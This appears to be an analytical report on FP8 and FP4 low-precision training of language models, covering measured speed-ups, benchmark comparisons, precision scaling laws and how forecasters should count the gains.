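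The largest documented FP4 training run is that of Nemotron 3 Ultra, which has 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active, and was trained on 20 trillion tokens. At six operations per active parameter per token, the run took about 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly twice the total for DeepSeek-V3 but less than the 10^25 FLOP or more that a frontier run uses.

*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports a loss gap below 0.4% between 4-bit and BF16 training. Earlier tests found gaps under 1% with 3 billion active parameters and under 0.6% with 8 billion, but the three figures don't necessarily show a trend because the latest comes from a different kind of test. Nvidia took checkpoints at 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens, switched them to BF16 for 74 billion tokens and compared the losses, instead of training a second model in BF16 from the start. For the first two checkpoints, the gap was still growing when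 the test ended, having risen from 0.27% to 0.33% and from 0.28% to 0.34%. Both checkpoints also came before the drop in the learning rate, when the gap had widened in the 12-billion-parameter run. The true loss gap from training this model in 4-bit is therefore probably larger than 0.4%.

The run diverged twice. Nvidia traced the first divergence, at about 8 trillion tokens, to small contributions being lost after it had started summing some output-layer gradients in BF16 instead of FP32 to save time. The problem was unrelated to FP4, and going back to FP32 for those sums fixed it. The second divergence came at about 16 trillion tokens, and Nvidia never found the cause. Switching the model to BF16 did not prevent it. Nvidia went back to about 15 trillion tokens, began lowering the learning rate early and shortened the planned run to 20 trillion.

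Switching to BF16 did not fix the second divergence, so 4-bit rounding at that moment is unlikely to have caused it. Damage from earlier rounding could still have built up, because activations in the model's early layers had been growing abnormally since about 7.5 trillion tokens. Only a long BF16 run of the same model could settle this, and it would cost more than the original run.

Outside Nvidia, the clearest example is Inkling 2 Small, which Thinking Machines Lab described in *End‑to‑End 4‑Bit Training* in November 2026. Its training used NVFP4 for the forward pass in the expert layers and MXFP8 for the backward pass. At most a third of its linear-layer arithmetic was therefore in 4 bits, and pretraining ran only 8% faster than in MXFP8 alone. The developers avoided FP4 in the backward pass because biased errors can accumulate there across layers and training steps. In Nvidia's measurements,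 most of the increase in loss from FP4 came from the forward pass. But a finished model runs only the forward pass, so one trained with 4-bit forward passes is ready to run in 4 bits.

Going by these public cases, FP4 adoption appears to be where FP8 adoption was a year or two earlier, with a few early users near the frontier. Most of the evidence comes from Nvidia's tests on its own model designs.

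### 4-bit releases of models trained in more bits

Many more models run in 4 bits than have been trained in 4 bits. Converting a finished model is easier because serving it takes only the forward pass. The developer rounds the weights once, and the rounding errors do not feed back into training.

The simplest method is to round the weights of an existing model. Red Hat (2026) did this for a range of open models, including versions of Qwen3 and Llama 4. The largest Qwen3 model takes up about 3.3 times as much storage in BF16 as in NVFP4. Developers can also train the rounded model further so that its outputs match those of the original, a method called quantisation-aware distillation. Nvidia used this for Nemotron 3.5 Super, and *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that the 4-bit version kept a median of 99.62% of the BF16 version's score across 36 benchmarks.

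Even models that Nvidia pretrained in NVFP4 go through a conversion before release, because the master weights are in FP32 and post-training changes them further. Nvidia used a separate tool, Model Optimizer, to make the 4-bit version of Nemotron 3 Ultra from the finished model. The table shows how developers pretrained each model and made its 4-bit version.

| Model | Main format in pretraining | 4-bit version |
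|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Super and Ultra | NVFP4 | converted after post-training |
| Inkling 2 Small | NVFP4 forward in expert layers, MXFP8 backward | same format throughout training |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | began from Nemotron 3 Super (NVFP4) | converted after post-training, with distillation |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | began from Nemotron 3 Nano (BF16) | converted after post-training |
| gpt-oss-120B | undisclosed | weights in MXFP4 |

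4-bit arithmetic needs both inputs in FP4, so a model with 4-bit weights does not always use it. When Nvidia measured the speed of gpt-oss-120B for comparison with Nemotron 3 Super, it used MXFP4 for the weights but MXFP8 for the activations. Some other versions of open models combine 4-bit weights with 16-bit activations, which saves memory but leaves the multiplications in 16 bits. An analyst therefore cannot assume that a Blackwell chip running a 4-bit model is working at its FP4 rate.

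## How much faster real training runs become

Switching from BF16 to FP8 doubles an H100's peak speed, but in controlled tests it made training only 1.3 to 1.6 times as fast. On GB300 chips, FP4's peak speed is three times that of FP8, but Nvidia's best-known result is a 1.9-fold gain that also reflects a switch to a newer chip. Estimates of usable compute need to use these measured gains, because the low-precision peak applies to only part of the work a chip does during training.

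### Why doubling the peak does not halve the training time

Only the matrix multiplications that the developer has moved to 8 or 4 bits run on the faster circuits. The attention core and any layers left in BF16 take as long as before.

Other steps do little arithmetic but still take time because they move data to and from memory. Normalisation, for example, rescales each token's activations. If an H100 normalises 8,192 tokens with 16,384 activations each, stored in BF16, it has to read and write about 540 megabytes in total. This takes at least 0.16 milliseconds at the memory speed of 3.35 terabytes per second listed in *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72 for AI Training and Inference*, a guide from the cloud company DataCrunch. Multiplying the same activations by a 16,384 × 16,384 matrix of weights takes at least 4.4 milliseconds in BF16 and 2.2 in FP8. The normalisation involves less than a thousandth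 of the arithmetic, but it takes 4% as long as the BF16 multiplication and 7% as long as the FP8 one.

The optimiser has the same problem because it reads and rewrites the FP32 master weights and its running averages of past gradients, whatever format the multiplications use.

Communication is harder to account for. Large models are spread over many GPUs, which constantly exchange activations and gradients. Training software greatly reduces the resulting delay by sending data while the chips calculate, but faster arithmetic leaves less time for this overlap. If a layer needs 10 milliseconds of calculation and 6 of communication, and the two overlap completely, the layer takes 10 milliseconds. When FP8 cuts the calculation to 5, the layer takes 6 because the chips have to wait for data, so the speed-up is 1.67 instead of 2. The delays depend heavily on how the GPUs are connected. In 2024,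 Patel and Nishball gave 900 gigabytes per second for the links between GPUs inside a GB200 rack and 50 for the network beyond it.

Scaling and rounding the numbers also takes time. A chip that reaches its power limit lowers its clock speed, so it may not sustain the listed peak.

### Calculating a partial speed-up

If a fraction f of the running time goes to work that becomes s times as fast, and everything else takes as long as before, then:

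speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

This is Amdahl's law. The fraction f is a share of running time, not of FLOP. Linear layers can account for 85–90% of a model's arithmetic but a much smaller share of its running time, because the remaining steps use the chip less efficiently.

For example, a training step might take 100 milliseconds in BF16, of which 65 go to multiplications that can move to FP8. FP8 halves those 65 milliseconds to 32.5 and leaves the other 35 unchanged, so the step takes 67.5 milliseconds, a speed-up of 1.48 times. If scaling and rounding add 3 milliseconds, the speed-up falls to 1.42 times.

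The table gives the speed-up for several values of f, measured each time as a share of the running time before the switch.

| f | BF16 to FP8 (s = 2) | FP8 to FP4 on GB300 (s = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.50 |
| 65% | 1.48 | 1.76 |
| 80% | 1.67 | 2.14 |
| 90% | 1.82 | 2.50 |

Multiplying the two columns along a row overstates the combined gain, because f shrinks after the first switch. In the example, the multiplications take 65% of the time in BF16 but only 48% in FP8, so FP4 has less left to speed up.

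Nvidia's FP4 recipe also keeps about 15% of the linear layers in BF16. On a GB300, where FP4 is six times as fast as BF16, the example then works out as follows:

9.75 (layers left in BF16) + 55.25 / 6 (layers in FP4) + 35 (everything else) ≈ 54 milliseconds

The FP4 step is 1.85 times as fast as the BF16 step and only 1.25 times as fast as the FP8 step. Even if FP4 multiplications took no time, the step would take about 45 milliseconds, so the speedup over BF16 could not exceed 2.2 times.

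Thinking Machines Lab got an 8% gain from FP4 in pretraining Inkling 2 Small, a real example of a small f. By the formula, the multiplications that moved to FP4 had taken about 15% of the MXFP8 running time if FP4 was twice as fast, or 11% if it was three times as fast.

### The same model in BF16 and FP8 on H100s

The cleanest way to measure how much a number format speeds up training is to train the same model on the same chips in each format. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) reports such tests, run with Nvidia's training software on one of Nvidia's own H100 clusters. It gives utilisation as a share of the chip's peak in the format used, so 54% in BF16 is 534 teraFLOP/s per chip, while 39.5% in FP8 is 782 teraFLOP/s. The last two columns below are calculated from the published figures.

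| Model | H100s | BF16 utilisation | FP8 utilisation | Speed-up | Implied f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 175B | 128 | 54% | 39.5% | 1.46 | 63% |
| Llama 3 405B | 576 to 2,304 | about 54% | about 43% | 1.59 | 74% |
| Llama 3 70B | 64 | 54.5% | 38.1% | 1.40 | 57% |
| Llama 3 70B | 2,048 | 53.7% | 35.5% | 1.32 | 49% |

The largest model gained the most, probably because larger matrices involve more arithmetic for every number the chip has to move. For the same reason, the testers split each layer of GPT-3 over four GPUs, even though eight were directly linked. The wider pieces kept the chips busier.

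FP8 sped up Llama 3 70B training less on larger clusters. When the cluster grew from 64 to 2,048 GPUs, training speed per GPU fell by 7% in FP8 but only 1–2% in BF16. Patel and Nishball found the FP8 drop surprising because the larger cluster only added more groups of GPUs, each doing the same amount of work in the same way. This pattern would arise if GPUs could finish communicating during the slower BF16 computation but not during the faster FP8 computation, though the tests don't establish the cause.

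Better software can speed up training about as much as a shorter number format. During 2024, updates to Nvidia's software raised utilisation in GPT-3 training from 34% to 54% in BF16 and from 29.5% to 39.5% in FP8. BF16 training in December was therefore nearly as fast as FP8 training had been in January. FP8's speed advantage over BF16 fell from 1.74-fold to 1.46-fold over the year, so a ratio measured on early software may not last.

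FP8 also saved energy. By December, Patel and Nishball estimated that GPT-3 training used 2.46 joules per token in FP8 and 3.63 in BF16, including the rest of the cluster and the data centre's overheads. The saving of about a third matters for owners who are limited more by electricity than by chips.

These benchmarks are more favourable than a full-scale run. Meta reached 41% utilisation when it pretrained Llama 3 405B in BF16 on 16,000 H100s, compared with 54% in the tests. When Meta later trained the model on sequences of 131,072 tokens, utilisation fell to 38%, because it spread the work on each sequence over 16 servers, which had to exchange more data.

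A new chip may also contribute little to large training runs when it first enters the stock. In August 2025, Patel and Nishball reported that nobody had completed a large training run on GB200 racks, because the software was immature and the copper connections inside the racks often failed. They calculated that a GB200 cost about 1.6 times as much to own and run as an H100, so it had to train at least 1.6 times as fast to be worth buying. Its peak speed is 2.5 times the H100's in both BF16 and FP8, so it would still be worth buying if it lost some efficiency, but not if it had long outages.

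### Llama 3, Llama 4 and DeepSeek-V3

For large FP8 runs, outsiders usually have to work out the achieved speed from published totals. For DeepSeek-V3, six operations per token for each of the 37 billion active parameters, over 14.8 trillion tokens, come to:

6 × 37 × 10^9 × 14.8 × 10^12 = 3.29 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek's technical report gives 2.664 million GPU-hours for pretraining, or 9.59 × 10^9 GPU-seconds. Dividing the training compute by this time gives about 340 teraFLOP/s per chip. Including attention in the compute raises the estimate to about 390 teraFLOP/s.

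Meta reported 390 teraFLOP/s per GPU for training Llama 4 Behemoth in FP8. The table compares Meta's and DeepSeek's results with Llama 3, using the H100's peaks of 989 teraFLOP/s in BF16 and 1,979 in FP8. DeepSeek used H800s, a version of the H100 for China with the same peaks. The Llama 4 row assumes that Meta used H100s.

| Run | Main format | Achieved teraFLOP/s per GPU | Share of 16-bit peak | Share of 8-bit peak |
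|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B | BF16 | 405 | 41% | 20% |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | FP8 | 390 | 39% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | FP8 | 343 | 35% | 17% |

Neither FP8 run was faster per chip than Llama 3 in BF16, but the models are too different for this to show that FP8 gains nothing in practice. Llama 3 is a dense model, while the other two are mixtures of experts, which have to send each token to the GPUs that hold its experts and do less arithmetic for the same amount of communication. The H800 also has slower links between chips than the H100, and Meta used about twice as many GPUs for Behemoth as for Llama 3.

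Patel and Nishball illustrate how much more mixture-of-experts models depend on the network than dense models do. On an older type of H100 cluster at Google, utilisation was 10% below average for a dense model of about 70 billion parameters and 15–20% below for a mixture of experts. Without a BF16 run of DeepSeek-V3 or Behemoth on the same cluster, nobody can say how much FP8 sped up either model. BF16 versions might well have been slower than Llama 3.

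A compute estimate that assumes a typical 40% utilisation of the H100's 8-bit peak implies about 790 teraFLOP/s per chip. Nvidia's software reaches that speed on dense models in benchmarks, but the two large FP8 runs achieved only about half of it. For mixture-of-experts models on Hopper chips, 40% of the 16-bit peak is much closer to what developers have reported, even when they train in FP8.

### Training times in MLPerf

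MLPerf Training, a set of industry benchmarks, measures how long a system takes to train a model to a fixed quality target. If a low-precision format needs extra steps to reach the target, the measured time includes them. The tests are short, though, so they can miss errors that build up over trillions of tokens.

Nvidia's most striking FP4 result is on the test based on Llama 3.1 405B. According to Nvidia's *3 Ways NVFP4 Accelerates AI Training and Inference*, 512 GPUs using NVFP4 finished it in 64.6 minutes, 1.9 times as fast as 512 GPUs using FP8 in the previous round. But the NVFP4 entry ran on GB300s, which have more memory, a higher power limit and more FP4 circuits than the GB200s used for the FP8 entry. Nvidia also doesn't say whether the software was the same, and it had at least several months to improve the software between rounds.

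The H100 tests of the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 allow a rough estimate of how much the format contributed. There, 74% of the BF16 running time seemed to go to multiplications that FP8 could speed up. After the switch to FP8, they would take 59% of the remaining time. Tripling their speed would make the run 1.65 times as fast:

1 / (0.41 + 0.59 / 3) ≈ 1.65

The other 15% or so of the 1.9-fold gain would then come from memory, power and software. This assumes that Blackwell chips divide their time as H100s do and that every FP8 multiplication moves to FP4. Nvidia's own recipe does not move all of them, so FP4's real share of the gain is probably smaller.

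A later comparison also suggests that the chip itself matters. In the June 2026 round, GB300 systems were up to 1.6 times as fast as GB200 systems of the same size, according to 快科技's *MLPerf 6.0训练榜单公布* (2026), a Chinese trade report. It attributes the gain to memory and power limits as well as NVFP4. The GB300's FP4 peak is only 1.5 times the GB200's, so if both ran in FP4, faster arithmetic cannot explain all of the 1.6-fold speedup.

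Rubin made its first appearance in November 2026. Nvidia (2026) compared it with the GB300 on seven tests, using equal numbers of GPUs:

| Test | GPUs | Rubin's speed relative to GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (mixture of experts) | 1,024 | 2.0 |
| gpt-oss 20B (mixture of experts) | 64 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (dense) | 72 | 1.6 |
| Llama 2 70B (fine-tuning) | 72 | 1.5 |
| FLUX.1 (image generation) | 72 | 1.5 |
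| Qwen3.5 397B (reinforcement learning) | 64 | 1.4 |
| DLRMv4 (recommendations) | 128 | 1.4 |

Rubin's peak throughput is 1.6 times the GB300's in BF16, 2.3 times in FP4 and 3.5 times in FP8. All seven training speedups are below the FP4 ratio, and six are no higher than the BF16 ratio. The largest was 1.9 times, for DeepSeek-V3, which took 4.14 minutes on Rubin and 8.03 on the GB300.

A count in H100-equivalents based on 8-bit speed treats one Rubin as 3.5 GB300s, but in these tests it did the work of only 1.4 to 2. Part of the gap may come from undercounting the GB300. Nvidia used NVFP4 for every language-model test in an earlier round, and if it did so again, the GB300s were multiplying at up to three times the 8-bit speed used in the count. Rubin's software is also new, so the ratios may rise. Nvidia has already improved three of the results in reruns that the benchmark's organisers have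 not verified.

MLPerf results from different cluster sizes are less useful for estimating what a stock of chips can do. According to the trade report, 8,192 GB300s finished the DeepSeek-V3 test in 2.02 minutes in June. Nvidia's 1,024 GB300s took 8.03 minutes in November, so eight times as many chips were only about four times as fast. The tests fix the size of the job, and a two-minute job is too small to use thousands of GPUs efficiently. Developers with more chips usually train larger models, and in the H100 tests of Llama 3 405B, utilisation hardly changed between 576 and 2,304 GPUs.

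### When FLOP understate growth

By contrast, a count of operations per second understates growth in the capacity to serve AI agents. Li's *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* gives Epoch AI's estimate of this capacity, which combines chip sales with the index from Li's *Inference Performance Index* (2026). At 4.6× a year, agent capacity doubles about every five and a half months, compared with about nine months for 8-bit compute.

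Memory matters because a language model generates its answer one token at a time. For each token, the chip has to read the model's weights from memory, and it uses each weight for one multiplication and one addition. An H100 can do about 590 FP8 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, so with 8-bit weights it would have to generate tokens for about 295 users at once to keep its arithmetic circuits busy. With 30 users, the circuits would be active only a tenth of the time, and doubling their speed would hardly help.

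Counting chips by arithmetic speed leaves out memory bandwidth. The H200 counts as exactly one H100-equivalent, but its memory is 43% faster, at 4.8 terabytes per second, so it can generate tokens up to 43% faster when reading weights is the bottleneck.

Agents need more memory than short chats do because their conversations can grow very long. A model stores intermediate results for every earlier token in the KV cache to avoid recalculating them. SemiAnalysis notes that in a long conversation this cache can outgrow the GPU's own memory, so the operator has to move part of it to slower storage.

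More memory can also allow a more efficient way of dividing up a model. SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* compares the two systems on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters. The two chips have the same 8-bit FLOP/s, but the GB300 has 1.5 times the FP4 speed and costs 1.2 times as much per hour. Going by these specifications, its performance per dollar should be at most 1.25 times as high. The measured figure was up to 2.31 times as high, because a GB300 rack had enough memory for a way of dividing up the model that did not fit on a GB200 rack. Total throughput was up to 2.83 times as high.

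Faster links help for a similar reason. Patel and Nishball described how an H200 system running GPT-4 loses efficiency when the operator splits each layer across more than the eight directly linked GPUs. Raising each user's speed from about 6.3 to 6.5 tokens per second cut total output per GPU by about 23%, because data had to cross the slower network. GB200 and GB300 racks link 72 GPUs directly.

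The combined effect can be far larger than the gain in arithmetic speed. Nvidia reports that GB300 racks ran up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as H200s on a benchmark that replays recorded coding sessions. The GB300's FP4 peak is 7.6 times the H200's FP8 peak, and each GB300 draws more power, so peak speed per watt rose by less than 7.6 times. The 20-fold gain is Nvidia's best case, for one model at one required response speed, so it is weak evidence about the average chip in use. But it is consistent with Li's finding that newer systems improve agent serving by more than they increase FLOP/s.

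This also affects reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many attempts at a task and then learns from the successful ones. Generating attempts is the same work as serving users, so memory and links between chips can matter more than peak FLOP/s during that part of the run.

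## What a low-precision operation is worth

Training on H100s is 1.3 to 1.6 times as fast in FP8 as in BF16, but the resulting model is usually slightly worse, so part of the time saved has to go into extra training to make up the difference. A low-precision operation is worth the number of 16-bit operations it replaces when both runs must reach the same loss. That number is roughly 0.85 to 0.93 for FP8 and about 0.4 to 0.9 for FP4, where it depends mostly on how well the training recipe controls rounding errors.

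### Fewer bits as fewer parameters

Researchers use formulas called scaling laws to predict a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, added the number of bits:

L = A × [N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))³]^(−α) + B × D^(−β) + E

- L is the final loss on text the model has not seen.
- N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.
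- P is the number of bits per number during training.
- γ sets how many bits the model needs before rounding stops mattering.
- A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the experiments.
- E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited parameters and data because text is partly unpredictable.

The expression in square brackets is the effective parameter count. The cube is there because rounding shrinks the count by one factor for the weights, another for the activations and a third for the attention keys and values.

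Kumar and colleagues fitted the law to 465 small models, with 30 to 220 million parameters and 1.5 to 26 billion training tokens. They simulated integer formats of 3 to 12 bits on H100s, rounding numbers only in the forward pass. They then checked the trend with floating-point formats on models with up to about 1.7 billion parameters.

The worth of a low-precision operation follows from the law because training compute is proportional to N × D. If an 8-bit model behaves like a 16-bit model with 83% as many parameters, each of its operations replaces 0.83 of a 16-bit operation. The table uses the published constants, including small offsets that the simplified formula omits, and Kumar and colleagues' assumption that speed is inversely proportional to the number of bits.

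| Bits | Worth of one operation | Speed relative to 16 bits | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.83 | 2 | 1.67 |
| 7 | 0.75 | 2.3 | 1.70 |
| 6 | 0.62 | 2.7 | 1.64 |
| 4 | 0.19 | 4 | 0.77 |

The net gain peaks at about 7 bits, in line with the optimum of 7 to 8 bits that Kumar and colleagues report. In their scaling law, this optimum is the same for every compute budget if the developer can choose the model's size. If the size is fixed, the best precision rises slowly with compute, because losing effective parameters does more harm to a small model trained on a lot of data.

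By these figures, 4-bit training would be worse than 16-bit training even with a perfect fourfold speed-up. But Kumar and colleagues used a single scale factor for each activation tensor, while NVFP4 has one for every 16 numbers. They also warn that their constants depend on the setup and that the trends matter more than the values.

### How later fits changed the picture

Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Floating-Point Quantization Training*, trained 366 models in floating-point formats, most with 41 to 679 million parameters. They found that the number of bits alone predicted the loss poorly, so they gave exponent bits, fraction bits and block size separate roles. Their law adds a penalty to the 16-bit loss:

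extra loss = (D^0.52 / N^0.24) × log₂(block size) / [11,335 × (exponent bits + 0.5)^3.19 × (fraction bits + 0.5)^2.95]

The penalty for low precision grows with the amount of training data, so beyond some point more training makes the model worse. For a model with a billion parameters, Sun and colleagues put this point at 27 trillion tokens in FP8 and 0.4 trillion in FP4. They estimated that the precision that makes the best use of compute lies between 4 and 8 bits for budgets from 10^21 to 10^31 operations.

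Nvidia's 12-billion-parameter NVFP4 run is a good test of the FP4 prediction. For a model of that size with blocks of 16, the law predicts a turning point at about 1.2 trillion tokens and a loss gap of about 5% after 10 trillion. The measured gap to FP8 was slightly above 1.5%, so the law greatly overestimates the gap for Nvidia's recipe, which uses techniques that Sun and colleagues did not test. The overestimate is more striking because Sun and colleagues rounded only three of the six inputs to the matrix multiplications.

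Better methods had already begun to shift the optimum. *QuEST* (2025), which presents a method for training with very few bits in the forward pass, reports that 4 bits consistently beat all higher precisions.

Castro, Panferov and colleagues (2025), in *Quartet*, extended the analysis to the backward pass. They introduced a training method that runs all three multiplications of a linear layer in MXFP4, and described its cost with two numbers:

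L = [A / (N × eff_N)^α + B / (D × eff_D)^β]^γ + E

Here γ is a fitted exponent, unrelated to the γ of Kumar and colleagues. Parameter efficiency, eff_N, depends on rounding errors in the forward pass. Data efficiency, eff_D, depends on the backward pass, where biased gradients waste some of the training data. For Quartet, eff_N is 0.64 and eff_D is 0.94. A developer can compensate for both losses by making the model 1/0.64 times as large and using 1/0.94 times as many tokens, so one low-precision operation is worth 0.64 × 0.94 ≈ 0.60 of a full-precision one.

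On a consumer Blackwell chip, Castro and colleagues measured FP4 training speed-ups of up to 2.6 times over BF16 and 1.8 times over FP8 for single transformer blocks. Multiplying these by 0.60 gives net speed-ups of about 1.6 times over BF16 but only 1.08 times over FP8, which they treated as lossless. A full training run would speed up less than a single block, so the small advantage over FP8 could easily disappear.

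### Does the penalty shrink in larger runs?

Under Kumar's and Castro's scaling laws, a bigger model or more data can always make up for rounding. Kim, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining*, argue that some of the damage is permanent. A weight can keep jumping between two rounded values however long training lasts, and biased gradients can keep pulling the model off course. They therefore extended Quartet's formula with a fixed penalty for each pass.

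They fitted it to 375 training runs of models with 280 to 910 million parameters, trained on 12.8 to 35.8 billion tokens. For NVFP4, the fixed penalties are 0.015 in the forward pass and 0.008 in the backward pass, on a total loss of about 3. For MXFP8, they add up to less than 0.003. On runs held out of the fit, the squared error was 1.6 to 11 times smaller than with Quartet's law.

A fixed penalty matters more as the rest of the loss shrinks. With the published constants, an NVFP4 operation is worth 0.78 of a BF16 one in a run of 10^20 FLOP but 0.56 in a run of 10^22. For MXFP8 the figures are 0.97 and 0.93. Assuming that NVFP4 is 3 times as fast as BF16 and MXFP8 1.8 times, Kim and colleagues calculated that the forward pass should switch from NVFP4 to MXFP8 at around 10^20 FLOP. They calculated that both passes should use MXFP8 from around 5 × 10^22 FLOP, which is less than a hundredth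 of the compute in a frontier run.

Their results also favour using 4 bits in the backward pass first, since it does two-thirds of the arithmetic and incurs about half the fixed penalty. Thinking Machines Lab did the opposite with Inkling 2 Small, and this also made the model ready to run in 4 bits. The best choice for training compute alone is therefore not always the best for a developer who also has to run the model.

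It is still unclear whether the penalty is permanent. In *Where, When, and How Many Bits?*, Wang and Mahoney (2026) proved scaling laws for a two-layer linear model trained with stochastic rounding. If the final model is an average over the whole run, its error can approach zero as the model and the training time grow, even with a fixed number of bits. Language models are far more complicated, so this shows only that low precision doesn't have to leave a permanent penalty.

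Larger experiments don't settle the question either. Agrusa and colleagues found that when every layer of a 30-billion-parameter model used NVFP4, the gap kept growing throughout training rather than staying fixed. Kim and colleagues' fits don't cover recipes that keep some layers in BF16. Their largest runs used about 1.6 × 10^20 FLOP, so applying their law at the frontier means extrapolating more than 60,000-fold in compute.

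### What a 1% loss gap costs in compute

A measured loss gap can be converted into compute without a precision scaling law. The 16-bit loss falls with compute C roughly as L = E + k × C^(−c), where k and c are fitted constants. If a low-precision run ends with a loss that is higher by a fraction g, a smaller 16-bit run would have done equally well. Its share of the original compute is

w = [(L − E) / (L − E + g × L)]^(1/c)

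In the fit by Kim and colleagues to their own BF16 runs, E is 2.546 and c is 0.242. A model of the best size for 10^20 FLOP reaches a loss of 3.080, of which 0.534 is reducible. A 1% gap adds 0.031 and raises the reducible part to 0.565:

w = (0.534 / 0.565)^(1/0.242) ≈ 0.79

A 16-bit run would have reached the same loss with 79% of the compute, so the 1% gap in loss is equivalent to losing about a fifth of the operations.

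The table shows the same calculation with four published fits. Kim and colleagues made the Llama fit, using 16-bit runs that Castro and colleagues published.

| Fit | Irreducible loss E | w for a 1% gap at 10^20 FLOP | w for a 1% gap at 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, Llama models | 1.650 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| Sun and colleagues | 1.906 | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| Kim and colleagues, Qwen3 models | 2.546 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
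| Kumar and colleagues | 2.765 | 0.67 | 0.07 |

At 10^20 FLOP, close to the size of the experiments, the fits roughly agree. The answer there depends on how steeply the loss is falling, which the experiments measure fairly well. At 10^24 FLOP the answers differ eightfold. If a fit has a high irreducible loss, very little reducible loss remains by then. In the Qwen3 fit only 0.058 remains, and a 1% gap adds 0.026, so closing the gap takes an enormous amount of compute.

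The irreducible loss is hard to estimate from small runs. Kim and colleagues got 1.650 from one selection of the Llama runs and 1.763 from another. Values from different studies aren't directly comparable, because the loss per token depends on the text and on how the software divides it into tokens.

Nvidia's comparison of MXFP4 and NVFP4 is a more direct check. The MXFP4 model needed 36% more tokens to close a gap of about one percentage point, which reduces the worth of an operation to 1/1.36, or 0.74. For a run of that size (8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, or about 5 × 10^22 FLOP), the two fits with low irreducible loss give 0.65 and 0.66, while the two with high irreducible loss give 0.44 (Qwen3) and 0.23 (Kumar). The Qwen3 and Kumar values are clearly too low, and even the other two may be somewhat low.

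### Net gains from FP8 and FP4

The next table multiplies the worth of an operation by the speed-up over BF16. The upper values of worth assume that every percentage point of loss takes 36% more tokens to offset, as in Nvidia's comparison. The lower values use the Sun fit at 10^24 FLOP. The FP8 speed-ups come from the H100 tests.

Nobody has published an equally clean test of FP4. Estimates of its value range from 1.85 to 2.6. The lower figure comes from the earlier worked example of a GB300 with some layers in BF16. The higher figure is the best FP8 result on H100s (1.59) multiplied by 1.65, the estimated factor that FP4 contributed, at most, to Nvidia's MLPerf gain.

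| Format and loss gap | Worth of one operation | Speed-up over BF16 | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP8, 0.25% | 0.85–0.93 | 1.3–1.6 | 1.1–1.5 |
| FP4, 0.4% | 0.77–0.88 | 1.85–2.6 | 1.4–2.3 |
| FP4, 1% | 0.53–0.74 | 1.85–2.6 | 1.0–1.9 |
| FP4, 1.5% | 0.39–0.63 | 1.85–2.6 | 0.7–1.6 |

FP8 is very likely a net gain. DeepSeek's 0.25% loss gap was an upper limit, so an FP8 operation may be worth more than the table suggests. Whether FP4 is better than FP8 depends on the size of its loss gap. At 0.4%, the figure Nvidia gives for Nemotron 3 Ultra, FP4 is probably better. At 1%, the two ranges overlap almost completely, and at 1.5%, FP4 could be slower than BF16 for a model of the same quality.

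Finishing an FP4 run in higher precision may be better than accepting the full loss gap. When Nvidia ran the last 18% of its 12-billion-parameter run in BF16, the loss matched the FP8 baseline. If FP4 is 1.85 to 2.6 times as fast as BF16, the whole run is 1.6 to 2.0 times as fast as one entirely in BF16. Multiplying that speedup by the worth of an FP8 operation gives a net gain of 1.4 to 1.9, compared with 0.7 to 1.6 if the whole run uses the FP4 recipe.

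All of these figures are based on loss as the measure of quality. Benchmark scores are often too noisy to show a difference between formats, so a developer who cares only about those scores might value a low-precision operation at close to 1.

### Hardware progress, algorithmic progress or both

Forecasting models often split AI progress into hardware, meaning more and faster chips, and algorithms, meaning methods that need less compute for the same result. Low-precision training could count as either.

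The argument for counting the speedup as a hardware gain is that it comes from circuits. An H100 has no 4-bit circuits, so it gains no speed from FP4 however good the training method is. Dally's breakdown of single-chip performance also treats number formats as a hardware gain.

The argument for algorithms is that the circuits are nearly useless for training without the right methods. Castro and colleagues compared several methods on the same 30-million-parameter model. The product of the two efficiencies is again the worth of one operation:

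| 4-bit method | Parameter efficiency | Data efficiency | Worth of one operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LUQ, floating-point version | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.001 |
| LUQ, integer version | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Quartet | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.60 |

A better method raised the worth of a 4-bit operation from almost nothing to 0.60 on the same chip. Castro and colleagues adapted some of the older methods from other uses, so the comparison may understate how well those methods work, but the gap is too wide for that to change the conclusion.

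Both arguments are right, because neither the circuits nor the methods produce much of a gain alone. There is no uniquely correct way to divide a joint gain, so a forecaster can put all of it under one heading or give each heading the square root, so that the two multiply to the right total. Putting the full gain under both headings counts it twice.

Suppose that a laboratory's 16-bit capacity grows 2.5-fold in a year, that better algorithms unrelated to number formats are worth a factor of 3, and that moving from BF16 to FP8 has a net gain of 1.3:

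- Counted once: 2.5 × 3 × 1.3 = 9.8
- Counted under both headings: (2.5 × 1.3) × (3 × 1.3) = 12.7
- Peak doubling under hardware, net gain under algorithms: (2.5 × 2) × (3 × 1.3) = 19.5

In the second line, the format contributes 1.3 × 1.3 = 1.69 instead of 1.3. On the logarithmic scale that forecasters often use, this exactly doubles its contribution, from 0.11 to 0.23 orders of magnitude. The third line is twice the correct total because it also uses FP8's peak speed without adjustment.

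A model can count the gain from FP8 twice, depending on how it measures algorithmic progress. If it uses the FLOP needed to reach a given loss, FP8 doesn't appear as an improvement, because it slightly raises that number, and the speed-up belongs under hardware. If it uses GPU-hours or dollars, the algorithmic figure already includes the speed-up, so the hardware figure should stay at 16-bit speed. DeepSeek-V3's 2.664 million GPU-hours, for example, partly reflect its use of FP8.

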